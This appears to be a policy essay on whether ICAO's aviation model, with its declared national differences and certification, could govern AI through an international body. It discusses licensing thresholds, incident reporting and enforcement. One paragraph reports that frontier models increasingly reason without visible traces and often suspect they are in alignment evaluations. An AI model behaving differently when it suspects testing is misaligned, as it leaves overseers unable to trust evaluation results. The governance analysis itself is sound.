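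Suppose a Norland developer discovers on 1 March that attackers are using its model to break into hospital networks. Under the Standard, the national regulator would know by 4 March. Norland's regulator might not know until 16 March, and hospitals abroad could remain exposed in the meantime. The notice doesn't shorten this twelve-day delay, but it lets foreign regulators prepare, for example by requiring any Norland developer that sells in their market to report to them directly within 72 hours. A regulator that never read the notice would not benefit from it, and still could not accuse Norland of breaking the rules.

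Under certification, the IAIO would compare the 15-day rule with the 72-hour minimum and, if it insisted on full compliance, refuse the certificate. Norland's developers would then lose access to participating markets. Manufacturers elsewhere would have to remove Norland's AI from products they wanted to sell in those markets, and chip exporters might refuse to supply Norland. Norland would face the same sanctions as a country with no AI law, even if it ran the three licensing regimes perfectly.

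The threat would probably get the law changed sooner. Norland's developers would lobby for a 72-hour rule, just as airlines have reason to lobby for better aviation oversight. If the developers succeeded, foreign hospitals would be safer. But the government would have little reason to disclose a shortfall the assessors had missed. It could also pass a 72-hour law and let developers ignore it, so the assessors would have to check when reports actually arrived.

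A mixed rule would be harder to certify. If Norland required a report within 24 hours when lives were in immediate danger and within 15 days otherwise, its rule would be stricter than the Standard in the worst cases and laxer in the rest. Norland could notify both differences, but the IAIO would have to decide whether the rule as a whole was good enough.

### Combining declaration with certification

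Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft's shortfalls are listed on its certificate. The IAIO could join the two designs by doing the same for countries. It could certify Norland, list the 15-day deadline on the certificate as an exception and let the exception expire on 1 January 2029. An importing state could accept the exception or insist on direct reports. Two governments could also settle the matter between themselves. Heffernan and Schwartz describe how the United States and the European Union agreed that their aviation rules were "sufficiently compatible" for each to accept the other's approvals.

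Some standards should probably allow no exceptions. If one country let its data centers serve unlicensed developers, companies from anywhere could train their models there, and licensing in other countries would be much less effective. A late incident report does less damage to the system as a whole. Aviation has a precedent for standards without exceptions, since countries may not depart from the rules of the air over the high seas.

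Penalties would also have to be lighter for states that declare their shortfalls. If a state lost its certificate whether it declared a shortfall or hid it, governments would hide what they could. The IAIO could withdraw the certificate for a hidden shortfall and attach only limited conditions for a declared one. The optional duty to enforce would need a similar change, because an importing state could not accept Norland's exception if its own certificate obliged it to shut Norland out.

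Declared exceptions might also make the sanctions easier to defend under trade law. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argued that import limits could be lawful under World Trade Organization rules, but noted that they might have to pass a "necessity test". Part of that test is whether a less trade-restrictive measure is reasonably available. For Norland, direct reporting within 72 hours is an obvious alternative, so a complete import ban might fail. Importing countries would have a stronger case against a country that licensed nobody.

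The main danger is that every government would ask for exceptions and then ask to extend them. An IAIO that attached exceptions to its certificates would need the power to refuse such requests, a power governments have never given ICAO.

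## Whether the model suits a technology that changes as fast as AI

ICAO's model would suit AI if five conditions held: international standards kept pace with the technology, experts agreed on enough to write them, states had national laws to implement them, other countries could limit the effects when a state departed from them, and the leading powers shared an interest in the system. Aviation meets some of these conditions only in part, so any shortfall for AI matters most where it is greater than aviation's.

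### Keeping standards up to date

ICAO usually takes two years to move a Standard from proposal to adoption, though it can shorten or lengthen this period according to priority. States then need more time to apply the Standard. The rules on wireless connections inside aircraft took thirty months from preliminary review to applicability, not counting the time specialists had already spent drafting them. A new method of rating the strength of airport pavements took effect in July 2020 and became fully applicable only in November 2024.

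AI agents have improved greatly in less time than ICAO normally takes to adopt a standard. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model scored 41.3 percent. If a government had proposed an ICAO-style standard for AI agents when the index appeared, the standard would normally be adopted in about October 2027.

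Member states' complaints about ICAO's timetable are often that it gives them too little time. The United States argued in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a 2022 Assembly paper co-sponsored by Thailand, that some applicability dates had been unachievable worldwide from the outset. The paper's examples included distress tracking and cockpit voice recorders that store 25 hours of sound. Before such a rule can work, manufacturers must design the equipment, regulators must write requirements, and service providers may have to build new infrastructure.

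Distress tracking was still causing trouble three years later. The Standard requires large new airplanes in distress to transmit their position at least once a minute. IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025) reports that ICAO revised the Standard twice, but airlines still did not fully comply and several states granted exemptions. IATA represents airlines, which pay for the equipment, so it has an interest in later deadlines. Aviation Business Journal's *IATA'S Long Shopping List Of Expectations For 42nd ICAO Assembly* reported that IATA has also blamed the long adoption cycle for exemptions and national differences.

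Other papers asked ICAO to move faster. Saudi Arabia's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into ICAO's Work Programs*, for the 2025 Assembly, argued that rapid technological change was straining the traditional way of making SARPs and proposed using AI to analyze data and help with drafting. But Peru asked the same Assembly to update ICAO's global air navigation plan less often, because states could not revise their national plans in time. The Assembly's technical commission agreed to a six-year cycle, according to ICAO's *Review Outcomes of 42nd Session of the Assembly* (2026).

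Drafting is only part of the delay. AI might help a panel write a Standard in weeks, but nearly 200 governments would still have to consult, legislate and train inspectors. An international AI body would face the same limit no matter how quickly its experts worked.

### A threshold that ages

The licensing threshold of 10²⁴ training operations that Trager and colleagues used as an example in 2023 is a good test of how quickly a number can go out of date. A common approximation for the training of language models is:

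operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 2.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would just reach the threshold. Within a year of the proposal, Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38 times the threshold, to train a model that it let anyone download.

Leading developers seldom publish such figures for their newest models, so the size of current training runs is harder to estimate. Trager and colleagues noted that model size had been doubling every ten months. At that rate, models would have grown sixteenfold in the forty months to December 2026. If training data grew in the same proportion, the number of operations would have grown 256-fold, and a model with the same relative standing as one at the 2023 threshold would now take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train.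 This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how outdated a fixed threshold can become in little more than the time ICAO needed for its wireless rules.

A threshold left at 10²⁴ would also cover modest models. A model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, would cross it after training on 21 trillion tokens, and Meta had already used about 15 trillion in 2024.

Better algorithms can let capable models fall below a licensing threshold based on computing power. If a discovery made training ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10²³ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁴, and would need no license. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, even though it would also need to raise it to spare ordinary ones. Trager and colleagues suggested that regulators could estimate efficiency by comparing the computing power used to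 train a model with its test scores, without learning the company's algorithms.

One remedy is to base standards on outcomes. Aviation rules often use an aircraft's mass as a stand-in for the kind of flying it does. *Policymaking and Processes for Innovation*, a 2022 paper by associations of manufacturers (ICCAIA), airports (ACI), air traffic controllers (IFATCA) and air navigation providers (CANSO), warned that new types of aircraft would force frequent changes to mass limits. It preferred rules based on purpose and risk, with strong oversight. An AI standard could likewise require a license for any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, regardless of the resources used to train it.

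Outcome-based standards go out of date more slowly, but they make national differences harder to identify. A threshold of 10²⁵ is clearly laxer than one of 10²⁴, whereas experts might argue for months over whether two countries' tests of "substantial help" are equivalent. ICAO has already had this problem with its performance-based Standards.

Another remedy is to keep the number out of the standard. The draft resolution attached to the United States paper calls for "broad, mature and stable provisions" in the SARPs, with technical specifications in separate documents as far as possible. The Council could change validated specifications without consulting states. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 25* records that in 2025 the Assembly's technical commission also supported references to standards from outside bodies, subject to validation. An AI standard could oblige states to license models above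 "the current threshold", and a technical committee could publish a new figure every six months. National laws would also have to refer to the current figure, or each revision would create a difference in every country that had copied the old one. Some legislatures would refuse to let a foreign committee change what their laws cover.

The United States also suggested starting with Recommended Practices and turning them into Standards once they had matured. This would give regulators something to use sooner, but countries would have no duty to notify differences, so others would know less about who was following the guidance.

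Much of what regulators ask of AI developers does not go out of date as AI improves. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours makes as much sense for an agent that completes 41 percent of freelance projects as for one that completes 2.5 percent. The pace of change is a serious objection to writing numbers and test methods into Standards, but a much weaker objection to common rules on reporting, record-keeping and the powers of regulators.

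### What experts could write down

ICAO generally writes Standards for technology that engineers already know how to measure. Even within aviation, some governments doubt that AI has reached that point. At the 2025 Assembly, some states said it was premature to develop a regulatory framework for AI in aviation, and the Executive Committee urged caution about being too prescriptive.

General AI standards so far deal mainly with how companies organize themselves. ISO, which writes voluntary standards for many industries, and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments of an organization that develops or uses AI. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Neither standard specifies how dangerous a model must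 be before its developer has to withhold it. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for deciding whether to withhold a model, but the company could follow that process and still decide badly.

National AI safety institutes test the models themselves, and their recent results show why a pass mark would be hard to set. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model thinks it might be in a test, its good behavior there is weak evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use. ICAO's limit on wireless power does not have this problem, because measuring a transmitter does not reduce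 the power it emits.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a model that gives usable instructions for an attack is capable of doing so whether or not it recognized the test. Governments could therefore agree on what must follow a failure before they agree on what counts as proof of safety. Trager and colleagues thought that tests of whether a model gives terrorist instructions or tries to coerce users might need little secret knowledge. They noted that the Alignment Research Center had already run similar tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

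The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended an international scientific body to build a common understanding of AI. The usual model for such a body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, publishes its main assessments only every six to seven years, so the paper proposed continual assessment and a registry of recent advances. It also warned that governments' shared use of terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centered" AI hides real disagreement.

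### National law to carry the standards

Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to adopt licensing, or something close to it, along with rules on liability. A June 2026 US executive order instead disclaims any licensing requirement and calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article describes the result as licensing in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

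Such a system would be hard to describe in a notice of difference, which would have to explain when and on what grounds the government intervenes. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Even if officials were examining every important model, an IAIO assessor could not verify that the United States met a licensing standard whose conditions were secret.

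The European Union could put a new international standard into law by amending its AI Act or the detailed rules under it. The Act is binding, provides for fines and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses, and foreign governments could read the amended text. But the EU would probably move slowly. When the European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, most of its provisions were not due to apply until two years after it entered into force. American officials can change their practice very quickly, but other countries may not be able to tell what has changed.

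Binding national law may not fit an international standard well either. China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment considered control of information the main purpose of the rules. China would have to fit an international standard on dangerous capabilities into a system it built largely for another purpose.

ICAO has never waited for every state to have adequate laws or enough inspectors, so this objection is weaker than it first appears. Trager and colleagues proposed that experienced AI regulators help other countries set up their own agencies before the IAIO began certifying anyone. The more serious difficulty is that the United States government has the capacity but has chosen an informal system, and technical assistance will not change that choice.

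### Containing a departure

A foreign airliner has to land, so local authorities can inspect it or turn it away, whereas an AI model can reach users over the internet or as a file. Trager and colleagues pointed out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and that a determined government could steal one. After a model's release, other companies can also add software that gives it new abilities, so the product in use may differ from the one a regulator examined.

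An import ban would keep an uncertified model out of legitimate products, but it would not stop criminals from using a copy, and their victims might live in countries that had imported nothing. Trager and colleagues gave the examples of AI-assisted phishing and a biological agent released far from where it was designed.

Some dangers in aviation can also reach another country without an aircraft landing there. ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025) describes repeated interference with satellite navigation, which the ICAO Council traced to Russia and North Korea. Neighboring countries could not end it by closing their airports to Russian or North Korean airlines. In a secret ballot on Russia, the committee voted 89 to 19, with 42 abstentions, to recommend a resolution condemning the interference as an infraction of the Chicago Convention. North Korean interference had continued despite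 Council decisions going back to 2012. A formal notice would have helped pilots prepare but would not have restored their navigation signals.

Whether an AI standard can allow national differences depends on how other countries could respond once notified and whether any resulting harm could be reversed.

| Subject of the standard | How other states could respond to a declared difference | Reasonable treatment |
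|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | Require direct reports from developers selling in their markets | Allow differences |
| Documentation of training and testing | Ask for the missing information before sale | Allow differences |
| Risk tests before deployment | Repeat the tests, if they have the staff and access to the model | Allow differences for a limited time |
| Protection of the most capable models against theft | Do very little once a thief has a copy | Allow no exceptions |
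| Public release of a model that has failed a test for catastrophic misuse | Do very little, because nobody can recall the copies | Allow no exceptions |

If a country gave public notice that it did not require strong protection for its models, thieves would know which models were easier to steal. An AI body could share such notices only with governments, as ICAO does with the findings of its security audits, but one of those governments might be hostile.

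The rule on public release would be the hardest to agree on. Many companies and governments value models that anyone can download, study and adapt, so a ban would have to be narrow. Countries would also have to agree on a test for catastrophic misuse. If one country with a leading developer did not join, the rule would largely fail, because users elsewhere could download that developer's models.

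A core of standards without exceptions would be easier to enforce before a model is trained than afterward. Trager and colleagues considered computing power the easiest input to control, since two developers cannot possess the same chip at once. States might still agree on which companies could rent 10,000 chips even if they could not stop a model file from crossing a border. Aviation's ban on differences over the high seas is only a partial precedent, because governments accepted it for airspace that none of them owned, while the AI core would apply to companies and data centers on their own territory.

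### Rivalry between the leading states

The permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree on what they want from aviation rules, but Trager and colleagues doubted that they agree on AI. They noted that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets, and a government might likewise use the IAIO's monitoring to learn about a rival's most advanced companies. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces this risk, but the people who write the standards may also need to know how the newest models work.

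After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to accept intelligence from governments under strict conditions that offered some protection against leaks. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, only a few of them saw the material, and states could brief the director general privately. An AI body could do the same, or it could consider a standard that a government recommended without explaining the technical reasons. Trager and colleagues conceded that an unexplained recommendation would persuade fewer people, and they did not expect such procedures to solve the problem completely.

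ICAO's experience shows that technical cooperation can continue despite considerable hostility. Its Council recorded serious concern about the interference with satellite navigation on 26 March 2025 and adopted the wireless rules two days later. But ICAO's legal director said in September 2026 that such disputes had become more frequent over the previous two or three years and took time and energy from work on standards, according to CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs*. Rules for aircraft radios also give no great power much of an advantage, whereas a rule that delayed the release of the best AI models might give one side an advantage, and each side would suspect the other of evading it.

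A difference filed by the United States or China would matter far more than one filed by a small state. The strongest public models come from American companies, and the best downloadable ones from Chinese companies. If the United States declared that it would not require risk tests before deployment, it would exempt the developers for whom the standard was written. Other governments could refuse to import American AI, but few would want to give it up. Thailand had to reform because its airlines needed foreign markets more than those markets needed Thai airlines. The leading AI powers face less of this pressure, since other countries largely depend on them for AI more than they depend on those countries as markets.

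Even so, a right to declare differences might be more useful with these two states than with any others. Neither is likely to accept a binding standard that it cannot depart from, and other countries would at least learn from a notice which rule applied instead. They do not get that information under the present American framework. A government that withholds the details from its own public might also withhold them from an international body, but under Article 38 that would be a breach of duty, which it is not today.

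The two governments also share some interests. Trager and colleagues thought all the permanent members would want to prevent global catastrophes and keep smaller groups from threatening them with AI. This suggests starting with protection against theft and terrorist misuse, where a rival's failure could hurt everyone, and leaving contested subjects such as surveillance to national law.

### One institution or several

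The Carnegie Endowment concluded that no single body could do all this work. AI is a general-purpose technology, so hospitals, nuclear plants and airlines need different standards, and the agencies that know those fields should write them. The World Health Organization and the IAEA have already begun doing so. ICAO is also an organization of governments, whereas private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI. The International Labour Organization gives employers and workers seats in each national delegation, and an AI body could include companies and civil society in a similar way. Great-power rivalry also makes a treaty with nearly universal membership hard to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment expected UN bodies to set minimum standards while smaller groups, such as the G7, adopted stricter rules.

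Having several institutions would ease some of the earlier difficulties. A small group can revise a threshold more quickly than 193 states, and its members may trust each other with technical secrets. But the Carnegie Endowment acknowledged that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, that governments can choose the forum that suits them, and that rival blocs could set up competing systems. National differences would also be harder to find. An airline can look up a country's significant differences in one national manual, at least when the government has published them properly, but a hospital buying an AI system might have to check the notices of a health agency, a standards body and two groups of governments.

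The Carnegie Endowment's paper contains a partial answer, though it does not mention Article 38. It proposes that countries report their AI regulations to an international clearinghouse, much as World Trade Organization members declare their subsidies, and suggests the International Telecommunication Union as a possible host. Governments could begin before agreeing on a single standard, because each would report its own rules. Once standards existed, the clearinghouse could also record where each country departed from them, whichever institution had written the standards.
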